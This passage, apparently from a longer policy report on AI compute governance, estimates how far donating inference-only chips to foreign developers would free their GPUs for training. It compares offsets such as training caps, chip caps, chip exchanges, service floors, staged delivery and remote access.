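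The policy also changes which chips a foreign gift would free for training. As Chinese developers move their serving onto domestic chips, the accelerators that a later gift could free will increasingly be Ascends, which would add less to training than Nvidia GPUs that had been doing the same amount of serving.

### Training on domestic chips

Some Chinese companies say they already train on domestic hardware. Meituan said in June 2026 that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on 50,000 domestic chips, Outlook Business reports. The model uses only about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token.

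Cunningham tested whether the claim was plausible. A common estimate of training compute is six calculations for each active weight and each token of training text. With the 35 trillion tokens that Meituan disclosed, this gives:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ calculations

By the same formula, V3 took about a third as many. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 chips of the likely type would need about 33 days at 30% of their theoretical speed. Meituan said its accelerators had less memory than an H800, which rules out Huawei's newer models, so he infers that they were Ascend 910Bs or something similar.

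He concludes that the account is technically feasible and consistent, but Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took or how efficiently the chips worked. Outsiders also cannot verify its statement that the run finished without going back to an earlier saved version. LongCat scores far below the leading models on independent tests.

Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports two similar announcements from early 2026, in which Zhipu and the state-owned operator China Telecom each presented a model as trained entirely on domestic chips. All of these claims come from the companies themselves, and Chinese companies have a political reason to advertise their use of domestic hardware. But the claims probably can't all be dismissed, and they are evidence against assuming that Chinese developers use Nvidia chips for training and all other chips for serving.

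That does not weaken the substitution effect. If a company can train on Ascends, donated inference chips can free its Ascends for training just as they can free its GPUs. But the announcements mean that sales of Huawei chips, like sales of the H20, cannot be used to measure the effect cleanly.

### What would isolate the effect

A developer that serves its models on Huawei chips and trains them on Nvidia's has not necessarily increased its training. It may have moved thousands of GPUs from serving to training, or it may have already been using nearly all of them for training and bought the Huawei chips to serve users it had been turning away. Both cases would look the same afterwards, so a researcher needs records of how the developer used each type of chip before and after the delivery to tell them apart.

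Comparing the developer only with its own past would still mislead, since most developers are buying more GPUs and gaining users anyway. A similar developer that received no inference chips gives an idea of what would have happened without them. Suppose, with invented figures, that one company receives chips able to do the serving work of 1,000 of its GPUs, and another receives none:

| The companies' own GPUs | Before | After |
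|---|---|---|
| With the delivery: serving | 2,000 | 1,700 |
| With the delivery: training | 3,000 | 3,900 |
| With the delivery: idle | 0 | 100 |
| Without it: serving | 2,000 | 2,200 |
| Without it: training | 3,000 | 3,500 |

The first company ends with 500 fewer GPUs on serving than the second, so half the donated capacity replaced existing or planned serving, and d is 0.5. It also has 400 more GPUs in training, so four-fifths of the released GPUs reached training, and the usable share, u, is 0.8. A researcher who looked only at the first company would have attributed all 900 GPUs it added to training to the delivery, more than twice the true effect of 400.

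The records would need to show weekly GPU-hours for each type of chip and each kind of work, for several months before and after the delivery. They should list inference for reinforcement learning separately from inference for users. The researcher would also need the number of tokens served, the requests refused and any GPUs bought, leased or scrapped, to check whether the additional serving filled a shortage and whether the two companies had been growing similarly.

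DeepSeek clearly keeps some of these records, since it reported its average and peak node use. But its published figures cover one day, one type of GPU and no delivery of new chips. *EasyScale* measured the effect of new software on an existing cluster, and the reports of the Huawei order describe a plan, so none of these sources contains the comparison.

Huawei's shortages could provide a fairly good test. If its chips arrive in batches, and the date of each batch depends mainly on the supply of memory, a researcher could compare developers whose chips came early with those still waiting. But Huawei might first supply the customers with the longest queues, who are the most likely to use new chips for additional serving. A donor has more control over its deliveries. It could ask for several months of records before sending anything, send the first batch to only some sites, and use the result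 to decide the size of the second.

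## Calculating the gain in training compute

A donor can estimate how many general-purpose accelerators a gift will move into training from the four quantities and the size of the gift:

training gain = u × min(S, d × N / r)

Here N is the number of donated chips, r the replacement ratio, d the displacement share, S the serving stock and u the usable share. The recipient would like to release d × N / r of its own accelerators, but it cannot release more than the S accelerators it uses for serving, and only a fraction u of those released can do useful training.

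### Three recipients

All figures in this example are invented. Each donated chip does a quarter of a GPU's serving work (r = 4), the recipient wants to use 40% of the new capacity to replace existing serving (d = 0.4), and 60% of the released GPUs are usable for training (u = 0.6). Every GPU that isn't serving is already training.

| Recipient | GPUs serving | GPUs training | Donated chips | GPUs released | Training gain | Increase in training stock |
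|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 30% |
| B | 400 | 100 | 20,000 | 400 | 240 | 240% |
| C | 300,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 40,000 | 24,000 | 12% |

A's 20,000 donated chips can do the work of 5,000 GPUs. A uses 40% of that capacity to replace existing serving. This releases 2,000 GPUs, of which 1,200 are usable for training.

B receives the same gift and would also like to release 2,000 GPUs, but it uses only 400 for serving. The first 4,000 donated chips are enough to release all 400, and the other 16,000 can only add to B's serving capacity.

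C is a much larger recipient, with a serving stock close to the adjusted estimate of 295,000 H100-equivalents for China.

B gains the most by percentage and C the least, but the order is reversed by number of GPUs. A donor worried about the most powerful models anyone can train should look at the number of GPUs, because C's additional 24,000 could do far more than B's 240. The percentage is more useful to a donor worried about new countries becoming able to train large models. Even after its gain, though, B has 340 GPUs in training, less than a tenth of what A had before the gift.

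A and C each gain one GPU in training for about every 17 donated chips, and B gains one for every 83. So a donor that wants to provide the most serving for each GPU added to training would send the chips to B.

### Converting GPUs into operations

Proposed limits on training usually count operations, the individual calculations in a training run. Suppose each GPU can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and training uses 40% of that. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, one GPU performs:

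10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty with limits in these units. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, or above 10²³ if it further trains an existing model, and would require approval for any run above 10²².

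| Recipient | Operations added over 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁴ before the gift | Time after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.2 days | 5.6 days |
| B | 7.5 × 10²³ | 289 days | 85 days |
| C | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours |

The times assume that all of a recipient's training GPUs can work on one run without slowing each other down, which is unrealistic for C.

A's added operations are nearly four times the proposed limit of 10²⁴, and C's are 75 times. Both could already exceed the limit within about a week, so the gift barely changes what they could do in a single run. B, the smallest recipient, is the only one that the gift takes past the limit within 90 days. Its added operations are below the limit on their own, but added to those from its existing 100 GPUs, they bring its 90-day total to 1.06 × 10²⁴.

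That result is close enough to the threshold that different assumptions could change it. If B's training ran at only 35% of the GPUs' full speed, B would not reach 10²⁴ within 90 days even with the gift. Scher and colleagues assume faster training, with 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of full speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that rate, B would need 117 days without the gift and 34 with it.

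The ban applies to each training run separately, so a recipient could obey it and still use the extra GPUs for more runs. A's gain is enough for three more runs of just under 10²⁴ operations every 90 days. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3's training compute at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so in 90 days A's gain could train roughly one more model of that size, and C's gain about 25.

The percentages can also be expressed as time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the number of operations needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. If extra computing and better methods are interchangeable, A's 30% increase is worth about three months of progress in methods, B's 240% about 13 months and C's 12% about five weeks. C's gain might matter most if C is close to the leading developers, since B could gain a year and still be far behind them.

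### Which input matters most

If S is not the limit, the gain is u × d × N / r, and doubling the displacement share has the same effect as doubling the usable share or halving the replacement ratio. The input the donor knows least about therefore matters most. The table changes one input at a time for recipient A, using illustrative ranges.

| Input | Range | Gain in training GPUs | Highest gain ÷ lowest |
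|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement share, d | 0.1 to 0.9 | 300 to 2,700 | 9 |
| Replacement ratio, r | 8 to 2 | 600 to 2,400 | 4 |
| Usable share, u | 0.3 to 1 | 600 to 2,000 | 3.3 |
| Serving stock, S | 3,000 to 9,000 | 1,200 throughout | 1 |

The displacement share, d, has the widest range and is the hardest to measure. A donor can test r in a laboratory and learn much about u from the layout of the recipient's data centres, but d depends on what the recipient will decide to do. For C, the same range of d gives a gain of 6,000 to 54,000 GPUs. That spread is several times A's entire stock, so paying to estimate d, for instance through a trial delivery, is most worthwhile when the recipient is large.

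For B, d hardly matters. B receives donated capacity worth 5,000 GPUs but has only 400 GPUs to release, so the gain is 240 at any d above 0.08. The donor should instead check the count of 400, since a single undeclared lease could double it.

Within the range in the table, the number of GPUs A uses for serving doesn't change how many it gains for training, but it changes the percentage increase in its training stock. If A had 3,000 of its 10,000 GPUs on serving, 7,000 would be training, and 1,200 more would be an increase of 17%. If it had 9,000 on serving, the same 1,200 would be an increase of 120%, from 1,000 to 2,200.

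S also sets the worst case. If every other input took its least favourable value in the table, the donated chips could replace 9,000 of A's GPUs, but A has only 6,000 to release. With the most favourable values, the gain would be 75 GPUs. A range of 75 to 6,000 isn't much use for planning, but a donor that would accept A training on all 10,000 of its GPUs wouldn't need to estimate d.

### Later purchases

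The ceiling of S applies only to accelerators the recipient already has. A recipient that planned to buy more GPUs for serving can use the donated chips instead and spend the money on GPUs for training.

Suppose B had planned to buy 500 GPUs a year for three years, 400 for serving and 100 for training. The gift can do the work of 5,000 GPUs, more than the 400 B already used for serving and the 1,200 it planned to add, so B cancels its purchases for serving. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each. At that price, B saves $37.5 million on chips over the three years.

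That money will pay for fewer than 1,200 more GPUs in training, because B also has to connect and power them. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) assumes that servers account for 71% of the cost of a training cluster, networking for 19% and energy for 10%. If the donated chips need as much networking and energy as the GPUs they replace, B saves only the cost of the servers. Each year, the savings on 400 serving GPUs then pay for 284 in training.

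| End of | GPUs training without the gift | With the gift | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 100 | 340 | 240 |
| Year 1 | 200 | 724 | 524 |
| Year 2 | 300 | 1,108 | 808 |
| Year 3 | 400 | 1,492 | 1,092 |

By the end of the third year, the gain is more than four times what the formula gives, and well over the 400 GPUs that B was using for serving when the gift arrived. If B put only 40% of the savings into training, the gain would still reach 581 GPUs.

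B can buy more GPUs only if someone will sell them. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia had begun deliveries by late August 2026 but still expected no data-centre revenue from China. The Institute for Progress argues that Chinese factories cannot make enough chips to meet domestic demand. When supply is this limited, one company can use its savings to outbid another, but the country as a whole gets few extra GPUs, and the money mostly raises prices. Export controls on GPUs therefore limit this part of the effect, and a donor that relaxes them while giving away inference chips should expect the gain in training compute to grow.

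### Electricity

The formula assumes that the recipient can run everything it receives. According to the Institute for Progress, an eight-GPU H200 server draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per GPU. If the chips donated to A needed as much electricity as GPUs doing the same work, all 20,000 would draw about 6.4 megawatts, not counting cooling. If A had only 3 megawatts to spare, it could run fewer than half of them, and its gain would fall from 1,200 GPUs to about 565. The donor should therefore include in N only the chips that the recipient can power.

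A shortage of electricity limits training less when the donated chips are efficient. If the recipient has no spare electricity, donated chips that use half as much energy per token as its GPUs still leave enough power to train on half of the GPUs they free. Taalas and other makers of specialised chips advertise low power use as a main selling point, so a donor cannot count on a power shortage to limit training.

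### Donated chips inside a training run

Donated chips that can load new weights can also generate the attempts that reinforcement learning needs. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) used 512 H200s to train the largest version of a model that learns to operate a computer. Half of them updated the weights and half generated attempts. Counting all 512 as training GPUs would miss the 256 that donated chips might replace.

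Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL-Hex*, measured how well the H20 and the H800 generate text and update the weights. Dividing the chips' rental prices by their reported costs per token shows that an H20 generated about 95% as many tokens an hour as an H800, but processed only 11% as many when updating the weights. For generation, r in the formula was therefore about 1.05. On the same rental budget, combining the two chips made training up to 1.5 times faster than using one kind alone. The H20 can train, so the experiment did not test an inference-only chip, but it directly measured how much a weak training chip can add to training when it only generates text. The largest model tested had only 14 billion weights.

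Adding chips for generation doesn't always speed up training much. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* reports that doubling the GPUs used for generation made the whole run only 1.2 to 1.3 times faster, although generation took 70 to 80% of the time. Halving the generation time would have made the run about 1.6 times faster, but extra chips don't shorten the wait for the longest attempt. Yan and colleagues avoided much of this delay by running generation and updating at the same time. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) takes a similar approach, with H800s doing all the updating while other kinds of chip help to generate. However, its tests used more H800s for updating than necessary, so they can't show how much a developer short of GPUs would gain.

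This use of the chips must be calculated separately, because raising S would not change the result for A. Suppose 1,000 of A's 4,000 training GPUs generate attempts. A could move that work to 4,000 donated chips and use the 1,000 GPUs for other training. Nearly all of those GPUs should be usable, because they are already in A's training clusters. The other 16,000 donated chips would add 960 GPUs by the ordinary formula. The total gain would then be 1,960 GPUs, almost two-thirds more than before. If the donated chips were hardwired, the gain would stay at 1,200.

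### GPUs that other buyers lose

The calculation so far leaves out the gift's effect on the supply of other chips. If a factory could have made GPUs with the same equipment and materials, the gift leaves fewer GPUs for everyone else. The letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation raised this objection to the H20, and the Institute for Progress raises it about the H200, which competes with Nvidia's newer chips for memory, factory time and packaging, the step that joins processor and memory.

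Nvidia appears to have made this trade in the opposite direction. In March 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the company had stopped making H200s for China and moved that factory capacity to its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin. UDN's *美中監管僵局難解…輝達傳將台積電H200晶片產能轉用擴產Vera Rubin*, a Taiwanese summary of the report, quotes one of the two people as saying this might bring forward Vera Rubin deliveries.

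Suppose every ten chips given to A displace one GPU that somebody else would have bought. The 20,000 donated chips then leave other buyers with 2,000 fewer GPUs. If those buyers would have used 40% of them for training, they lose 800 training GPUs while A gains 1,200. The worldwide total rises by only 400 training GPUs, but A gains 2,000 relative to everyone else. The 800 lost GPUs are an offset for a donor worried about the total amount of training in the world, but a further harm for one that wants to stay ahead of A, especially if the other buyers are its own companies.

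Worldwide training compute stays the same if every 100 donated chips deprive other buyers of 15 GPUs. Donated chips built like the H20, with the same kind of memory and packaging as a GPU, could displace far more. If each one displaced a whole GPU, other buyers would have 8,000 fewer GPUs for training, and worldwide training compute would fall even though A's rose.

A shortage of manufacturing capacity makes such a trade more likely. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports a SemiAnalysis forecast that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, will not fully meet demand for at least two years. The fast memory in GPUs is also scarce, and takes about three times as much factory capacity as ordinary memory. The shortage may ease first in packaging. Industry estimates in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs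 20% CoWoS price increase* put TSMC's packaging capacity at over 106,000 wafers (silicon discs that each hold many chips) a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027.

The donor can avoid much of the problem by choosing a chip that uses different parts and factories. TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) points out that Nvidia's Groq 3 contains none of the scarce memory, and SamMobile (2026) reports that Samsung makes the chip in South Korea. A gift of Groq chips would therefore take little from the supply of GPUs, unless the donor followed Nvidia's design and paired them with Rubin GPUs, which need that memory.

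## Choosing commitments and caps that offset the gain

Recipient A has 10,000 GPUs, with 6,000 serving users and 4,000 training models. If it receives donated chips that do the serving work of 5,000 GPUs, and wants to use 40% of that extra capacity for training, it will move 2,000 GPUs from serving to training. Some of these may be too scattered to train well at first, but A could bring them together later, so a donor negotiating an offset should plan for all 2,000.

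The donor has six main ways to reduce or reverse that gain:

| Option | What it limits | Cost to the recipient | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | The size of training runs, or total training compute | Slower model development and foreign inspectors | The recipient hides training, or does more runs of a permitted size |
| Cap on general-purpose chips | GPUs the recipient owns, buys or rents | Less room to expand | The recipient moves the GPUs it already has |
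| Chip exchange | GPUs the recipient keeps after the gift | Loss of its most flexible hardware | The gift is too small, or the recipient gives up its worst chips |
| Service floor | GPUs that can leave serving | Running GPUs on work it may not need | The recipient fills the floor with work of little value |
| Gift sized to new demand, in stages | Donated capacity available to replace existing serving | A smaller and slower benefit | The recipient waits for the last delivery before moving its GPUs |
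| Remote access | How long the recipient has the extra capacity | Dependence on the donor | It frees GPUs for as long as it lasts |

### A cap on training

Of these, only a training cap limits what the donor is worried about, A's training. If A may do no more training after the gift than before, the donor doesn't need to know how many inference chips replace a GPU or how A wants to divide its capacity between training and serving. All the donated capacity goes to users, and A's serving capacity rises from the equivalent of 6,000 GPUs to 11,000.

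MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, is an example of possible terms. Besides banning runs above 10²⁴ operations, it would require a developer to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computing needed before any run above 10²². Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could exempt work it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

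These terms wouldn't offset the gift, because A could still use its extra GPUs for more runs of a permitted size. The inspectors could refuse those runs, but the draft sets no total for them to enforce. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical limits. That treaty also set no total, so each side could conduct as many tests within the limit as it liked.

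A donor should therefore ask for a cap on total training. For A, the cap would be about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations every 90 days, which is what its 4,000 training GPUs can perform. The cap has to include the operations that the donated chips use to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. Otherwise A could move that work to the donated chips and use its whole allowance for updating weights.

A cap fixed at today's level takes away more than the gift adds if A was already planning to expand. Suppose A would have increased its training GPUs by 20% a year without the gift, from 4,000 to 4,800 and then 5,760. The donor could let the cap rise along that path and still cancel the gift's effect. But A has an incentive to exaggerate its plans, so the donor should look for evidence from before the negotiations, such as signed orders and power contracts.

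Better training methods also weaken a fixed cap. If they cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, the donor would have to lower the cap by two-thirds annually to keep A's models from becoming more capable. Scher and colleagues would instead restrict research into such methods, which is a much larger demand. A donor that only wants to offset its gift doesn't need this restriction, because A would have benefited from better methods even without the gift.

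### A cap on general-purpose chips

If A agrees never to own more than its current 10,000 GPUs, it can still move 2,000 of them to training the day after the donated chips arrive. A cap on chips therefore doesn't prevent the immediate gain, although it limits the worst case.

It is more useful against later purchases, which put recipient B 1,092 training GPUs ahead after three years in the earlier example. If the donor limits B to the 100 new GPUs a year that B had planned to buy for training, the gain stays at the 240 usable GPUs released on delivery. B can still do everything it had planned, because the gift covers all the serving for which B would have bought another 400 GPUs a year.

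American export policy offers two models for such a limit. The first is the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) reports that most countries could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice as many if they reached an agreement with Washington. The official limit was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of arithmetic speed, which is about 49,900 H100s at the 15,824 units per chip that Scher and colleagues give.

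The real limit was much higher because of the exceptions. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s didn't count towards the cap, according to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*, so 30 buyers each placing one such order could have imported more than the whole national allowance. A local company with special authorisation could obtain about 320,000 GPUs outside the cap. American cloud companies could also build there if they kept no more than 7% of their computing power in any one such country. The rule also didn't restrict chips the country already had or bought from China. American officials doubted that Chinese companies could export many, according to the Carnegie Endowment, but a donor whose cap has to last for years can't assume this will stay true.

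Nobody knows whether the caps would have worked. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce them, and repealed them in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The second model is the limit on shipments of Nvidia's H200 to China, which is half the number shipped to American customers. The Commerce Department's rule (Federal Register, 2026) also requires exporters to certify that making the chips for China won't divert factory capacity from American customers. A donor could copy this condition to protect the supply of GPUs.

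A limit proportional to the donor's own supply is easy to justify, but it can allow a large increase. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cite an estimate that China could have bought just under a million H200s. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so those chips would have increased China's total stock, as ChinaTalk estimated it in April, by more than a third.

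China bought far fewer, apparently because Beijing discouraged the purchases. The ten approved companies could have bought up to 75,000 each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI chips*, for a total of 750,000. But Financial Express reports that by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related licensed chips in the quarter before it stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The 50% limit may never have stopped a sale, so the episode is little evidence of whether such a limit can hold when the buyer is eager.

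Tang and Tran also report that Beijing let some companies import foreign chips only if they bought a minimum number of Chinese ones. An import limit would have missed the increase from those Chinese chips. If the recipient makes its own accelerators, the donor needs a cap on the recipient's total stock, including domestic chips and those rented abroad. Scher and colleagues' draft goes further and would allow limits on the world's annual production of AI chips, with room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly. The donor's cap should limit training power rather than the number of chips. Otherwise, A could triple its computing power under a cap of 10,000 chips by swapping each old GPU for a new one three times as fast.

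### Exchanging old chips for new ones

In a chip exchange, the recipient hands over or retires some of its GPUs in return for the donated chips. Asking A for the 2,000 GPUs that the gift would otherwise release removes less than half of the gain. After giving up 2,000 GPUs and receiving the equivalent of 5,000, A has 3,000 GPUs' worth of extra capacity. It wants 40% of that in training, so it still moves 0.4 × 3,000 = 1,200 GPUs to training.

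Asking for more GPUs in return reduces the gain, but it also makes the gift less useful to A. If A hands over 5,000 GPUs for chips that do the work of 5,000, its capacity stays the same, with 4,000 GPUs still in training and the same number of users served. That removes the gain entirely, but it leaves A with no reason to accept the gift.

A larger gift avoids the problem. Suppose the donor offers 40,000 chips, equivalent to 10,000 GPUs for serving, in return for all 6,000 of A's serving GPUs. A would then like to train on more than 4,000 GPUs but has only 4,000 left. Its serving capacity still rises by two-thirds, from 6,000 GPUs to the equivalent of 10,000.

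| Gift, in GPUs' worth of serving | GPUs handed over | GPUs training afterwards | Serving afterwards, in GPUs' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 5,200 | 7,800 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

The general calculation uses the gift's value in GPUs, G, the number of GPUs handed over, E, the serving stock, S, and the share of extra capacity that the recipient wants in training, t:

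gain = min(t × (G − E), S − E)

If the recipient wants to use any of the extra capacity for training, the gain is zero only when E equals G or E equals S. Setting E equal to G also cancels the benefit, so an exchange alone works when the gift exceeds the serving stock and the recipient gives up all of that stock.

The recipient takes most of the risk in such a deal, because the benefit depends on the replacement ratio. If replacing a GPU takes eight donated chips instead of four, A's 40,000 chips replace only 5,000 GPUs, and A can serve fewer users than before. A would be wise to test the donated chips on its own workload before giving anything up. It may also have work that the donated chips can't do, such as running a model they don't support. If that work needs 1,000 GPUs, the donor could leave those out of the exchange, on condition that A keeps using them for serving.

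The donor has to specify which GPUs it wants. If A chose, it would hand over the chips that are worst at training. If it had 6,000 H20s, it could give them up and lose only about 900 H100s' worth of training power. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 dealt with a similar problem by naming the warships that each country had to scrap. An exchange could likewise list GPUs by serial number. Scher and colleagues would include these numbers in a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. In their draft, broken and surplus chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and owners can't salvage the parts. An exchange needs both rules if A retires its GPUs at home. If A sells them abroad instead, the gain may appear in another country.

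If the donated chips can load new weights, the donor has to ask for more GPUs in exchange and give more for them. In the earlier example, 1,000 of A's 4,000 training GPUs were generating attempts for reinforcement learning. After handing over its 6,000 serving GPUs, A could move that generation onto donated chips and use the 1,000 GPUs for other training. To prevent this, the donor would have to ask for 7,000 GPUs and offer a gift worth more than those GPUs. If the chips are hardwired, asking for 6,000 is enough, but A could then serve newer models only by taking GPUs back from training.

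### A floor under serving

Under a service floor, A promises to keep 6,000 of its own GPUs on serving. If A's stock of GPUs doesn't change, this has the same effect as a training cap, with 4,000 GPUs in training and the equivalent of 11,000 in serving. A floor may be easier to win political support for, because A promises to serve its public without accepting an explicit limit on its ambitions.

American school funding shows where such promises can go wrong. Title I, the federal programme for schools with many poor pupils, has two rules to stop local governments from cutting their own spending when they receive the grant. Under "maintenance of effort", a district can generally keep its full grant if its spending from state and local funds is at least 90% of the previous year's. Under "supplement, not supplant", the federal money must add to what the district would have spent without it.

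The rules don't seem to have been enough. In a 2004 study of years when both rules applied, the economist Nora Gordon found that when a district's Title I grant changed, its own school revenue at first stayed the same, but within three years local governments had offset a substantial part of the change. This suggests that the first few months are too early to judge a service floor.

The 90% margin would be dangerous in a chip agreement because it compounds. If A had to keep only 90% of the previous year's serving GPUs in use, it could go from 6,000 to 5,400, then 4,860, then 4,374. After three years it would have moved 1,626 GPUs to training without breaking the agreement. A fixed floor of 6,000 avoids this but doesn't account for growth. If A would have needed 9,000 serving GPUs by the third year, it can keep 6,000 on serving and put the other 3,000 into training as it buys them.

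The second rule's weakness was that nobody could observe what a district would have spent without the grant. Since the law changed in 2015, a district has instead had to show that its method of dividing state and local money among schools ignores whether a school receives Title I funds. A recipient of chips could likewise adopt a fixed rule for its own GPUs that ignores the donated chips. If A agreed to use 60% of its own GPUs for serving, it would serve with 6,000 now and 7,200 if its stock grew to 12,000. The donor wouldn't have to guess at A's plans. But a company might refuse to fix the share for long, since its needs can change as quickly as Anthropic's did.

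The agreement must also define serving. If any inference counts, A could meet the floor by generating training data. The safest definition counts only GPU-hours spent on requests from outside users. A's floor would then be about a million GPU-hours a week (6,000 GPUs for 168 hours). If A instead promised a number of GPUs serving at noon, it could move them to training every night, as DeepSeek did.

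A strict floor can be wasteful. A wanted only 9,000 GPUs' worth of serving, but the floor leaves it with 11,000, so it would have to keep 2,000 GPUs running on work it hardly values. The donor could let A switch them off or rent them out for inference, since it cares only that they aren't used for training. It could also be made physically difficult to move GPUs to training. Scher and colleagues point out that training needs much faster connections between chips than inference, so slow network cables would effectively limit GPUs to serving. A could replace the cables later, but that would take time, and inspectors would notice if they visited regularly. The slow cables might also prevent A from serving models too large for a few chips.

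### Smaller gifts, delivered in stages

If the recipient has a queue of users, the donor can limit the gift to the chips needed to clear it. Suppose A would need another 1,500 GPUs to serve everyone who wants its models, and the donor sends chips equivalent to that many. If A puts only 20% of extra capacity into training while the queue lasts, it moves 300 GPUs, compared with 2,000 for the larger gift.

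The low figure may not last. Once A has cleared its queue, it may again want 40% of its capacity in training. With the equivalent of 11,500 GPUs, that means 4,600 in training, a gain of 600. A may also have been planning to buy GPUs to clear the queue itself, in which case the gift saves it the money. And if A knows that the size of the gift depends on the size of the queue, it can lengthen the queue by limiting its service. The donor should therefore measure the queue using records of refused requests from before the offer.

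Delivering the chips in stages gives the donor a chance to correct mistakes. It could send a quarter of them every 90 days, as often as Scher and colleagues would have states update their chip registers, and hold back the next batch if A's training had grown by more than the agreement allowed. The first delivery could wait until A had declared its existing chips. The MIRI draft gives states 120 days to do this. Scher and colleagues also consider a faster start for the biggest sites, with clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents declared in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30, but they warn that declaring chips in steps gives a state more opportunities to hide them.

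The donor's leverage shrinks with each delivery. After three batches of four, A has only a quarter of the gift left to lose. After the fourth, it can move its 2,000 GPUs to training and lose nothing, unless another commitment is still in force. Staged delivery is therefore best for finding out how a recipient behaves, and is a poor substitute for a cap. Hardwired chips are a partial exception, because a recipient that wants current models will always need another delivery.

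### Remote access instead of chips

Dennis and colleagues distinguish sharing access to AI systems, through applications or APIs, from transferring computing power. When donors share access, they keep the hardware and run the models themselves. Tang and Tran point out that cloud companies already meter each customer's use and can in principle reduce or withdraw access immediately.

Withdrawing access would punish a recipient that broke its promises. Suppose A receives access worth 5,000 GPUs, moves 2,000 of its own to training, and the donor then cuts off access. A's serving capacity falls from 9,000 GPUs to 4,000, a third less than the 6,000 it had before the gift, until it moves the 2,000 back. The threat of this loss is a real deterrent, and it doesn't weaken over time as the threat of withholding staged deliveries does.

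Leicht doubted that China would accept rented chips because of the same threat, and Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the dangers of benefit sharing generally. They also note that people in most countries can already use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so a donor offering remote access would have to provide something better than what is already on sale, perhaps guaranteed capacity or a much lower price. Such an offer might suit a small state with little hardware, but a state that wants independence will probably value chips more.

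If the donor rents out GPUs rather than just access to a finished model, the recipient may be able to train on them. The American rule of November 2026 addresses this with a licensing threshold of about 760 H100s. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that sites working as a single pool count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting its chips between buildings. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems.

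A customer might still divide its work among unrelated providers. Members of a working group that Tang and Tran consulted thought that if a developer could split a sensitive job across ten clusters, the monitoring threshold would have to be ten times lower. The American threshold would then fall to about 76 H100s, which would subject many more university groups and small companies to monitoring. Tang and Tran also expect that if renting becomes harder, some customers will buy or smuggle chips instead. So a donor offering remote access still needs to count the chips the recipient owns.

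### Whether a training cap makes the special chips unnecessary

If a donor can verify that A is keeping to a training cap, the donor might as well give A ordinary GPUs. They are already in production, they run any model, and the cap prevents A from training on them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a true inference-only chip would take at least two years to develop. The MIRI draft takes roughly this approach. It lets GPUs stay in use under inspection and lets members trade AI chips with a presumption of approval.

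The reply is that inference-only chips leave less capacity to monitor, and less available for training if A leaves the agreement. After a gift of 10,000 GPUs, inspectors would have to watch 20,000 that could train. If the gift consisted of inference-only chips doing the same work, there would be 10,000, and with the exchange described above only 4,000. Now suppose A leaves and puts every GPU it has into one run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the MIRI limit. At the same speed as in the earlier calculations, the run would take:

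- 145 days after a gift of 10,000 GPUs;
- 289 days after an equivalent gift of inference-only chips;
- 723 days after the same gift combined with the exchange.

The longer A needs, the more time other states have to respond. Scher and colleagues considered lengthening that time by destroying existing AI chips, but thought the benefit wasn't clearly worth losing the services those chips provide. Inference-only chips could reduce that loss, because a country could retire many of its GPUs and keep serving its users.

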